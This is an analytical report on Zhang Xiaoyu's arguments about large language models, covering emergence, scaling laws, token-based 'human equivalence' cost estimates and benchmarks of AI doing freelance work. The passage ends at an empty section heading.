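# Zhang Xiaoyu's commentary on large language models after ChatGPT

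## Who Zhang Xiaoyu is, and why ChatGPT looked different from earlier technologies

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar who writes about the history of technology and who turned to artificial intelligence after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. Zhang mainly claims that large language models are the first technology to produce intelligence, that their scale explains how they do it, and that they may grow into a civilization that succeeds our own. Many of these claims depend on comparisons with earlier technologies, so a reader has to check what Zhang says about printing presses and coachmen as well as about AI.

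Zhang trained in the history of political thought and went to Germany for doctoral study, then turned to technology after science students asked what philosophers thought of it. A series of books followed, beginning in 2021: *Technology and Civilization* (技术与文明), *Commerce and Civilization* (商贸与文明) and *Industry and Civilization* (产业与文明). *The Pre-history of AI Civilization* (AI文明史·前史) came out in 2025, and its title reflects its argument that human history so far is a prologue to AI civilization.

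This report's record of Zhang's commentary begins with a conversation Zhang had with Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic, at the end of 2024. The fullest texts are an essay from August 2025 and an interview from January 2026, which the Chinese technology site 36Kr carries in English translation. Some of the disagreement between Zhang and other Chinese scholars arises because they were describing different models. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and several of the scholars who disagree were writing about that first version in 2023, while Zhang was describing stronger models from two or three years later.

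### What a language model does, and Zhang's four concepts

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a vast number of adjustable values instead of hand-written rules. It learns to predict text, which it processes as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾, 2023) describes the training in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*. Developers first gather an enormous quantity of writing from the internet, split it into tokens, and have the system learn which tokens tend to follow which. After enough training, it predicts the Chinese for "but also" after the Chinese for "not only", though nobody has taught it grammar. People then supply good answers, score the system's own attempts, and use the scores to adjust it further. Learning from human feedback is one of the things that set ChatGPT apart from the earlier model GPT-3, according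 to the journal article *人工智能大模型* (2023).

General intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any human being. Neither term is Zhang's own. The 2025 book adds four concepts that are:

- Emergence (涌现): simple rules, at a large enough scale, turn a simple system into a complex one.
- Human equivalence (人类当量): how many people a model is worth, judged by how fast and how cheaply it produces tokens.
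- Algorithmic judgment (算法审判): algorithms treat people by neutral rules, and so return to people the way they treat one another.
- Civilization contract (文明契约): an agreement under which a superintelligence spares humans so that its own successors will spare it.

These rest on Zhang's belief that ChatGPT did not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Zhang bases this belief on what the technology does and how fast it came.

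### Producing intelligence and transmitting it

Zhang argues that language models produce intelligence, while earlier technologies only packaged or transmitted intelligence that came from people. A printed book carries its author's thinking to readers, and the internet carries the same pages further and faster. Software packages a programmer's solution so that people who could never have worked it out can use it. Someone who asks a language model to find the flaw in an argument gets a reply that nobody wrote beforehand.

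Zhang's view goes further than most of the praise that ChatGPT received at the time. Wang Xingfu (汪行福, 2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问*, reports that Henry Kissinger ranked it as the most important invention since printing. Bill Gates thought it was no less important than the internet or the personal computer, according to Zhao Juecheng and Liu Caiyu (赵觉珵 and 刘彩玉, 2023), in *ChatGPT打响大模型热潮第一枪!*. Both men ranked ChatGPT among earlier inventions, while Zhang thinks it belongs in a separate category.

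ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026) agrees that something large happened in 2022 but describes it differently from Zhang. It says that the browser and the internet's protocols made information easy to obtain from 1995, and that ChatGPT then did the same for knowledge, so that looking things up, summarising them and combining them across disciplines no longer takes years of education. In this account, the model compresses what people already know and makes it easy to distribute widely, which is transmission in Zhang's sense. One way to choose between the two descriptions would be to give a model a question that no person has answered. If it can answer, then describing it as a distributor of existing knowledge is wrong.

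Taken literally, Zhang's phrase "the first technology to produce intelligence" is false, because older machines also gave good answers that no human had supplied. A pocket calculator can multiply two eight-digit numbers that quite possibly nobody has multiplied before, and no one stored the result in it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in May 1997, found moves that its programmers could not have found. DeepMind's AlphaGo did the same at the board game Go, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game entirely by playing against itself. If producing intelligence means giving such answers, AlphaGo Zero is a purer case than ChatGPT, which learned from human writing.

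Those machines lacked range. AlphaGo, for example, could not explain its own moves or draft a will. The textbook chapter *AI 进化史* describes the path from Deep Blue to GPT as a chess player becoming an all-rounder, and this is the better form of Zhang's point. The amended claim would be that language models are the first machines to produce answers across an open-ended range of tasks, on request and in ordinary language. This is weaker than Zhang's claim, but it still separates language models from printing and ordinary software, and it is enough for comparing models with workers.

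Xu does not grant even this much. Xu argues that human knowledge rests on a two-valued logic that separates knowing from not knowing, which a system built on token statistics can at most imitate from outside. Xu traces the model's tendency to invent facts to this limit. A second paper, *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (Xu, 2023), describes ChatGPT as the old chatbot joined to deep learning, with no real scientific novelty, and attributes its partial success to massive investment in training text. When Xu tested it on dialogue for literary characters, it reproduced stock exchanges and missed the characters' inner conflicts.

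This fairly described much of what ChatGPT did in early 2023. It fits less well now that models have proved mathematical statements for which no proof existed in any text they could have learned from. The charge of brute investment is a weak objection to Zhang, who also credits scale for the results but, unlike Xu, is impressed by them. Xu's point about invented facts holds up better. When errors look just like correct answers, every answer is less useful because someone has to check it.

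Zhang and Xu are also partly addressing different questions. *Hello, AI*, a university introduction to the subject, uses a table from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook that sorts definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether their standard is human beings or rationality. People who ask whether ChatGPT really understands language are asking about human-like thought, while engineers who score a model are asking whether it acts well. Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, concerns behaviour. Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, observed that many users felt ChatGPT had not only passed the test but made it obsolete. Zhang's "producing" makes most sense as a claim about behaviour, and Xu's denial is mainly about thought, so both could be right.

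The historian Zhao Siyuan (赵思渊, 2025), in *人工智能与“历史学家的技艺”*, takes a more cautious view, which may be sounder. Zhao thinks large models seem to be more than tools, partly because of how they acquire their abilities, since reasoning may appear suddenly during training on huge amounts of data. But earlier techniques could already handle the meaning of text to some degree, and Zhao acknowledges that many scholars still group the new models with those techniques.

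### The coachman's generation

Zhang's second reason is speed. In Zhang's account, older technologies took about a generation to spread. When the motor car arrived, coachmen could keep working until they retired, and their children could see the change coming and choose another trade. ChatGPT reached what Zhang calls doctoral level in four years, less time than a doctorate takes. A student could begin training for a profession and find at the end that a machine had already reached the same level.

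The four years are a round figure. When Zhang gave the January 2026 interview, ChatGPT (released in November 2022) was a little over three years old and GPT-3 (May 2020) was more than five and a half. Four years fits best as the time from GPT-3 to September 2024, when OpenAI, which made GPT-3 and ChatGPT, released its o1 model and reported that it outscored people with doctorates on a test of hard science questions. The choice of dates matters little, because all of these spans are short compared with a career.

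The example of the coachmen is a bigger problem. They had decades of warning if we count from 1886, when Karl Benz patented a motor car, but for most of the first twenty years cars were toys for the rich, and few coachmen had reason to worry. After Ford brought out the cheap Model T in 1908, the change was quick, at least in the big cities. New York's last horse-drawn streetcar stopped running in 1917, when a driver who had been twenty-five in 1908 was thirty-four, with most of a working life still to go.

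Retirement can't have saved such people. More likely, they kept working because cars need drivers too. Peng Wensheng (彭文生, 2026) makes the general point in *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* with a small example. If one worker can mind two machines, a factory that goes from two machines to four needs a second worker. Machines can also raise employment indirectly, because lower costs raise incomes and people spend the difference. None of this guarantees an easy transition for workers. Power looms ruined England's handloom weavers well within a working lifetime, and many went on weaving for falling wages because they had no better work. Zhang contrasts the speed of ChatGPT with a gentle handover from parent to child, but only some earlier technologies spread that way.

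Zhang also measures the two technologies differently, counting the years until the car had displaced the carriage but the years until ChatGPT could do a certain kind of work. Cars could outrun carriages long before they put many coachmen out of work, so a consistent comparison would look at how quickly employers are replacing people with ChatGPT.

Zhao and Liu report that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of release, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. But trying a free chatbot takes an evening, while replacing a coachman required a car, a usable road and an owner who had worked out that the change was worth the money.

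AI's abilities can improve much faster than businesses put them to use. At a forum, the economist Peng presented research on what AI would do for economic growth over the next ten years. Another speaker objected that AI's progress should be measured in quarters, months or even weeks, and put the boost to growth at 10 to 20 percentage points, ten times the figures Peng had cited. Peng's own test is whether the businesses that use AI become more productive. In the second quarter of 2026, hardware makers led the rise in AI shares in China and the United States while companies that apply AI lagged behind, which is roughly what one would expect if ability were running ahead of use. Share prices are a crude gauge, though, because they reflect what investors expect. Peng also points out that if AI never replaces much labour or makes firms more efficient, jobs are safe but the investment is a bubble.

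Yang Haiyan (杨海燕, 2026), in *AI替代人类，还有多长的路要走？*, thinks that AI is still a long way from replacing humans because of technical bottlenecks, organisational constraints and institutional limits. People are also resisting AI. In March 2026 about 2,400 mental-health professionals in northern California went on strike for a day, partly because AI might replace therapists, and in June voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in the city. Such resistance delays replacement, though unevenly, since a strike may keep a therapist in work while a ban in one city probably sends the data centre elsewhere.

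Other figures that seem to show slow adoption need careful interpretation. In *AI进入职场，真正要面对的可能不是机器*, Zhuang Jiachi (庄家炽, 2026) cites an OECD estimate that only about 1% of workers have advanced AI skills. This is weak evidence about displacement, because workers can lose their jobs to a technology they don't know how to build, as coachmen did to the engine. Zhuang also cites a more relevant finding from the International Labour Organization, that generative AI is more likely to change the tasks within jobs than to abolish whole jobs at once.

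The evidence on adoption counts against Zhang for people already in work, who are safe as long as their employers are slow to change, as many are. It counts much less against him for the coachman's child, who is still choosing a trade. That trade has to exist when the training ends, so the child needs to know what machines will be able to do in five or ten years. When AI's abilities advance faster than a student can finish a degree, the choice becomes a guess, and slow adoption may only postpone the trade's decline until after graduation. The commentary *AI就业末日为何不会到来* (2026), from the financial outlet 第一财经, rejects the idea of a jobs apocalypse but comes close to Zhang on this point. It says the real challenge is whether AI advances faster than society adapts.

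A survey by Tencent and Fudan University suggests how workers experience this. Zhuang reports that the respondents most skilled with AI scored 71.3 on an index of personal anxiety, against 60.5 for beginners, although they were also far more confident of adapting. Zhuang explains that skilled users have seen their own advantages disappear, as when a new product feature makes a prompting trick unnecessary or a popular tool drops out of use after a few months. Of the 6,691 people who took part in both rounds, 54.3% felt uneasy that AI could do the core tasks of their work, and 62.0% worried about losing out to somebody who used AI better. The survey measured fears and can't show that anyone has lost a job. But most of these people fear a colleague with a better tool, and a colleague can start using one long before the employer has reorganised anything.

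## Emergence: how Zhang explains the intelligence of large models

Whether large models keep improving depends on why they have improved so far. Zhang's explanation is emergence, summarized in a formula that translates as "simple rules + large scale = system upgrade". Zhang adds two conditions, diversity and time. In a language model, the simple rule is to predict the next token and correct the error, and the scale is that of the network and its training text. Diversity matters because a model trained on a billion copies of one sentence would learn only that sentence.

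Zhang supports the formula with older examples. Cells form an organism, though each cell only responds to the signals around it and none has a plan of the body. Ants form a colony. An ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home, and other ants follow the trail and add to it. A shorter path gathers scent faster because ants finish it sooner, so the colony settles on it although no ant has compared the paths. Neurons form a mind, though a single neuron does little more than fire when the signals reaching it are strong enough. The last example is money, which coordinates a market economy. Zhang points to China's reform and opening-up, which began in 1978. A farmer who sees the price of pork rise can raise more pigs without knowing who wants the pork or why.

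These examples show that simple parts can make a complex whole, which few people would dispute, but they don't show that scale causes the complexity. The air in a living room contains roughly a billion billion billion molecules, all following simple rules, yet it produces only such things as temperature and pressure. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in the cerebellum, so the arrangement of neurons must matter as well as their number.

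China is the most awkward example for Zhang. It already had more than 900 million people before the reforms, so its upgrade came from better rules rather than greater scale. For instance, the reforms let farmers sell what they grew beyond a quota.

Zhang concedes that the formula is a belief rather than proven science. That seems right, because the formula lists ingredients but doesn't predict the size at which a system should change. Language models are a better test of it than ants or economies, since researchers can build the same system at many sizes and measure each one.

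### Why a scaling law does not show emergence

Zhang conflates the general idea of emergence with scaling laws and with the sudden appearance of new skills. A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. In its simplest form it is L = aC^(−b), where L is the error, C is the training computing power, and a and b are constants fitted to measurements. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated b at about 0.05 in 2020, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

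Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

A scaling law can't show emergence by itself because it describes the same steady improvement at every size, with no point where the system changes in kind. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) says that emergence occurs when a system reorganises so that a new, shorter description can predict its behaviour, as fluid dynamics predicts how water flows without tracking individual molecules. One sign of this would be a scaling law whose exponent changes at a certain size. By this standard, a constant exponent suggests that the system didn't reorganise, or not enough to show in the average error.

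Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the "simple rules" half of the formula. In water or a quartz crystal, complex behaviour comes from simple parts interacting. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are different, because they take in structure from a complicated environment. Most of Zhang's examples are of this second kind. Ants follow simple rules, but natural selection shaped those rules over a very long time. The rule for training a language model is also short, but the model learns from text that contains centuries of human reasoning, and training adjusts billions of values to fit that text. Zhang partly allows for this with the condition of diversity, but the formula still gives the rules credit that probably belongs to the text.

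### The dispute over sudden abilities

The sudden jumps looked like better evidence for Zhang. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues also describe a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was at fault. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

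A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then p multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right |
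|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model whose accuracy on single tokens rises steadily from 50% to 80% still seems almost unable to do the task. A further rise to 99% looks like a breakthrough. Quanta Magazine reported that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo scored addition by how much of the digit sequence was right, the improvement became gradual.

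Any pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump, even on a one-word answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple example. A hidden score z grows with model scale s as z = a log s + b, and the model passes when z exceeds a threshold τ. The reported result is zero until s reaches e^((τ−b)/a) and one beyond that point, although z rises smoothly throughout.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the error was already falling at model sizes where scores were still close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right.

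Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This is close to a direct denial of Zhang's "system upgrade", but the metric argument doesn't establish it. Krakauer and colleagues point out that emergence does not require an abrupt change, so neither a smooth curve nor a jump can settle whether it has occurred. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the dispute to be partly about what counts as being able to do something. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, so anyone who needs the sum will prefer the exact-match score.

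Later experiments found jumps in performance that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) revisited two multiple-choice tests, using the probability a model gave to the correct choice and a squared-error score. Both measures began to improve markedly only once the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed in their random starting values. The models' results on addition formed separate clusters even on a continuous measure.

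Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported the most informative experiment in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They looked inside models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In a single run, the probability of the right number stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next.

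The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The researchers copied the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the version after the leap into the version before it, which recovered most of the gain without further training. The sudden skill therefore had an identifiable cause inside the model, which is the sort of evidence that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The result also suggests a more modest role for scale than Zhang's formula does. Larger models were more likely to learn the skill and learned it sooner, but luck in the starting values mattered too. These were tiny models doing simple tasks, and a reasoning skill in a model a thousand times larger may develop differently.

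The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. Researchers still can't say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. Zhang can fairly claim that some skills arrive suddenly. But that falls well short of showing intelligence, and Krakauer and colleagues insist on the distinction. They reserve the word "intelligence" for solving many problems with a few compact ideas, which rules out the pocket calculator.

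### Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, much of the progress has come from methods that Zhang's formula leaves out. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats reasoning models as a new class because they undergo reinforcement learning after the initial training and search for solutions while answering. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked in attempts that earned a reward, for example by reaching a correct answer. Many of these models also write out long chains of reasoning before they reply.

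The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear example in January 2025. Reinforcement learning raised its R1-Zero model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The network stayed the same size, but its chains of reasoning grew longer during training. Size still mattered, since a much smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it in a similar way.

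Zhang could reply that rewarding right answers is itself a simple rule, and that a great many attempts amount to scale and time. But a formula that broad would fit any training that works, and no result could count against it. A more natural reading is that DeepSeek changed the rule while the size stayed the same, as China's reformers had done. If so, scale is one of several causes of the models' abilities, and a forecast based on scale alone could be too high or too low.

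### Xu, Guo and Bostrom

Xu Yingjin, who dismissed ChatGPT in 2023 as the product of brute investment, describes the same simple rule as Zhang and finds it clumsy. Xu imagines a foreigner who learns kung fu at the Shaolin temple without sharing a language with the master. The student copies a move, gets a smile or a blow, and guesses again. Xu argues that a neural network learns in much the same way, and that this works only because a computer can guess so many times. The comparison makes the method seem cruder than it is, because training uses the error to calculate which way to change every connection, while the student learns from a blow only that something was wrong.

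Xu also predicted that the approach could not keep improving, because it rested on no insight into how human intelligence is built. He argued that since these systems learned from short passages, they would never follow the links between distant sentences in *War and Peace*, or read a new novel and list its characters and their relationships. These predictions have failed. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens at once, enough for all of *War and Peace*, and people now routinely ask models to list a novel's characters.

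In the later paper *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu still recommends a different approach, in which separate cognitive modules work together. To make the case against Zhang, Xu would need to find a task on which larger and better-trained models make no progress, or point to a modular system that matches them after learning from far less text.

Guo Yike (郭毅可), the provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is much closer to Zhang on emergence. In an interview in August 2026, Guo said that new abilities appear when a model grows past a certain size and unprogrammed structures form in the space where it represents meanings. But he thinks emergence and hallucination, the invention of plausible falsehoods, come from the same process. A model pieces together what is statistically likely and does not reason from causes, so the process that produces a surprising insight will also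 fill a gap in the model's knowledge with something made up. Guo concludes that hallucination can't be eliminated.

One finding in Wei and colleagues' survey complicates this. Researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the chance that it was true. That method beat the usual way of judging a model's confidence only in the largest model they tested, which had 52 billion parameters. A model's ability to spot its own errors may therefore also grow with scale. To support the coin comparison, Guo would have to show that models go on inventing things at much the same rate as their other abilities grow.

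Guo also sees AI as extending human ability, while Zhang expects it to grow into a civilization of its own. The two hold similar theories of emergence, so the theory doesn't settle this disagreement. In Guo's view, machines do more and more of the execution, while people define what is valuable and make the final choice. To refute Zhang, Guo would have to show that people can keep making that choice once machines do most of the work. Whether they can depends on institutions at least as much as on how networks learn.

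In 2026 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), raised a different problem, that scaling could slow. This is a serious possibility because of the cost of chips and electricity. If Kaplan's exponent b is 0.05, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. A slowdown for lack of money or electricity would delay what Zhang predicts, but it wouldn't count against Zhang's explanation. The explanation would be in doubt if models stopped improving while their computing power and data were still growing. Scaling could also slow while better training methods kept models improving, in which case Zhang would be right that progress continues but wrong about why.

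## Human equivalence: comparing the cost of models and people

Zhang uses human equivalence, which converts a model's tokens into a number of people, to infer what will happen to workers from what models can do. If the conversion is sound, most people who work at a computer cost their employers hundreds of times as much as a model that could do the same work.

### Aschenbrenner's count and Zhang's

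Zhang's interviewer credits the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* does count "human-equivalents". Aschenbrenner supposes that by 2027 there will be tens of millions of chips for running models, at about a dollar an hour each. GPT-4 Turbo then cost three cents per thousand tokens, so a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, and the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. Aschenbrenner guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the chips' hourly output by that rate gives the equivalent of about 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments.

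Zhang does a similar calculation, but uses it to argue that models can replace workers. Aschenbrenner assumes models that can already do the whole job of an AI researcher, and calculates only how many copies the chips could run. He adds that the exact numbers don't matter much, and that once machines do 70% of a job, the other 30% quickly becomes the bottleneck.

In Zhang's comparison, a person produces about 200 tokens a minute and at most 200,000 a day, while a model produces a million in a second for one yuan. At that price, the model can match a person's maximum daily output for 0.2 yuan. Zhang sets this against a daily wage of 100 yuan, which makes the model 500 times cheaper. At a million tokens a second, it also produces as much as 300,000 people working at once.

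Zhang's assumptions favor people. Two hundred tokens a minute is roughly the speed of ordinary speech, and producing 200,000 at that rate takes nearly seventeen hours. A wage of 100 yuan a day is below the legal minimum in Shanghai. More realistic figures for people would make the model look even cheaper, so any problem with the calculation must be in the figures for the model.

### What the tokens cost, and what they buy

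One yuan per million tokens was a low but not absurd price when Zhang gave the interview. DeepSeek charged three yuan per million output tokens in late 2025. The strongest models cost far more. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that price, and at about seven yuan to the dollar, generating Zhang's day of human output costs 56 yuan, which reduces the model's cost advantage from 500-fold to less than twofold.

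The speed needs a bigger correction. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the firm Artificial Analysis measured the model at 45 minutes and $26.54 for an average task. If the whole sum went on output, it bought about 660,000 tokens, or some 250 a second. Producing a million tokens a second would therefore take at least 4,000 such tasks running at once. That is the combined speed of a large installation of machines, and an employer can't work out from it how soon one piece of work will be ready. Anthropic also charges double to run Fable 5.2 two and a half times faster, so it is a mistake to combine the lowest price with the highest speed.

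A deeper problem is that tokens are a poor unit of work. Suppose that one model solves a problem in 10,000 tokens and another needs 40,000, at the same speed and the same price per token. The two models have the same human equivalence, although the second takes four times as long and costs four times as much. O'Shei notes that one real model, Fable 5.2, used almost four times the median number of tokens on the same set of tests. In TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), the Stanford professor Christopher Potts discusses "tokenflation", his word for the possibility that token use is growing faster than the value it produces.

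This helps to explain why cheaper tokens haven't meant smaller bills. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices have fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models has risen, and compares this with how more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Some of the extra tokens surely go to work that nobody would have paid for before. But an employer deciding whether to replace someone needs to know the cost of a finished task. Fable 5.2's average of $26.54 is about 186 yuan, nearly two days of Zhang's wage, though those were hard test problems and an easier job would go to a cheaper model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

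### From doctoral level to replacing workers

Zhang's argument about employment runs as follows:

1. Models reached doctoral level by 2025.
2. About 1% of people hold doctorates.
3. So models outproduce 99% of people, at 0.1% to 1% of the cost.
4. So employers will replace those people with models.

The claim about doctoral level holds up well if it means answering exam questions. OpenAI's o1 scored about 78% on a science test where people with doctorates scored about 70%, though OpenAI warned that this didn't make the model more capable than a PhD holder in every respect. In mathematics the claim has since become too modest, because models have done far more than a doctorate requires. OpenAI's October 2026 report *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents a proof by the company's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a famous problem about how sharply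 waves can focus that had been open since 1991.

The figure of 1% is about right for rich countries, but it doesn't support Zhang's argument. A doctorate shows that someone completed research in one specialism; it doesn't rank people by how well they work. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry isn't better than 99% of people at nursing or selling insurance, and neither is a machine that matches the chemist in an examination.

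Even for desk work, an exam leaves out much of the job. An exam question comes with everything needed to answer it and usually has one right answer, and nobody has to act on the result. An employee often has to find out what the client wants and notice that a file is missing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give some reasons why models do better on tests than at work: test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, they often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

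Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models eleven tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. An article that lacks a third of what its editor asked for isn't ready to publish, so this score doesn't mean the models can do two-thirds of an employee's job. Stronger models came out within weeks, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met Epoch's standard for its staff either. That is a demanding comparison, as plenty of office work is more routine than theirs.

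Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is closer to Zhang's view. He defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. But he says that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. One could therefore accept nearly all of Zhang's claims about ability and still doubt that they apply to 99% of workers.

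### The cost of an accepted result

A better measure would count the work that a client accepts, and include the cost of finding out whether it is acceptable:

cost per accepted result = (token cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose each attempt costs 10 yuan in tokens and 30 yuan in somebody's time to check, and 40% of attempts succeed. Each accepted result then costs 40 / 0.4 = 100 yuan, and the model is no longer cheaper than a person on Zhang's wage who does the same job in a day.

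| Case | Tokens (yuan) | Checking (yuan) | Success rate | Cost per accepted result (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 30 | 40% | 100 |
| Zhang's token price | 0.2 | 30 | 40% | 75.5 |
| Checking costs half as much | 10 | 15 | 40% | 62.5 |
| Success rate doubles | 10 | 30 | 80% | 50 |

With these invented figures, the model is only about a quarter cheaper than the person, even at Zhang's own token price. Once tokens are cheap, lowering their price further hardly helps. Most of the remaining gains come from better work and easier checking, which human equivalence leaves out.

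The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worth repeating. If the model fails because the job is beyond it, the employer has to pay a person instead, but the break-even point is the same. Trying the model first saves money when tokens and checking together cost less than the success rate times the price of the human work. In the starting case, both amounts are 40 yuan.

Mathematics is the best case for Zhang because checking is so cheap. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture was in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, a day after the models found it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove, but they needn't read through thousands of failed attempts. Under these conditions, counting machines as people makes sense. According to Live Science's September 2026 article *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI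 used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Counting each agent as one person, that is about 440 years of full-time work. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up Buckmaster's unpublished approach, and OpenAI denies having seen it.)

### Freelance work as a test

Most paid work has no such automatic check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that is probably the best test of Zhang's inference, because it uses jobs that people did for money. The benchmark contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the files that came with it and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional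 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then compare the two results and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. In October 2025, when models could already pass doctoral examinations, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude. Nearly 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files, about 36% were incomplete, and one kind of failure was a video that ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes.

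Progress since then has been fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Better models explain only part of the rise to July, because the testers had also given the agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. An employer doesn't much care which part of the system improved, so the whole rise counts in Zhang's favour.

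The published costs are enough for a rough estimate using the formula. The July test allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. In the original study, one evaluator took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable, which would cost about $4 at the freelancers' average rate of about $22 an hour. If the model spent its full allowance, the total would be $154 per attempt. At a success rate of 15.8%, that is about $970 per accepted project, more than the $633 the average professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3%, it is about $370, which is below the average price but above the median of $200, so the model would save money on large projects but lose it on small ones. This assumes the same success rate for both, which is reasonable because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

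These figures could be wrong in either direction. Many projects probably used less than the allowance, and prices are falling. But the evaluators could compare the model's work with the professional's. A real client couldn't, and a floor plan is harder to judge with nothing to compare it with. GPT-5.5 once delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while the actual 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. The checking can't yet be automated either. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, GPT-5.5's success rate came out at 17.9%, nearly three times the 6.3% found by human evaluators.

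The 41.3% rate also doesn't translate to 41.3% of jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score on such self-contained tasks can't show that a machine could take over a whole profession. This is a fair objection, but it offers little reassurance to freelancers who sell self-contained projects. For them, Zhang's forecast looks much more plausible now than it did a year ago.

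### Employment so far

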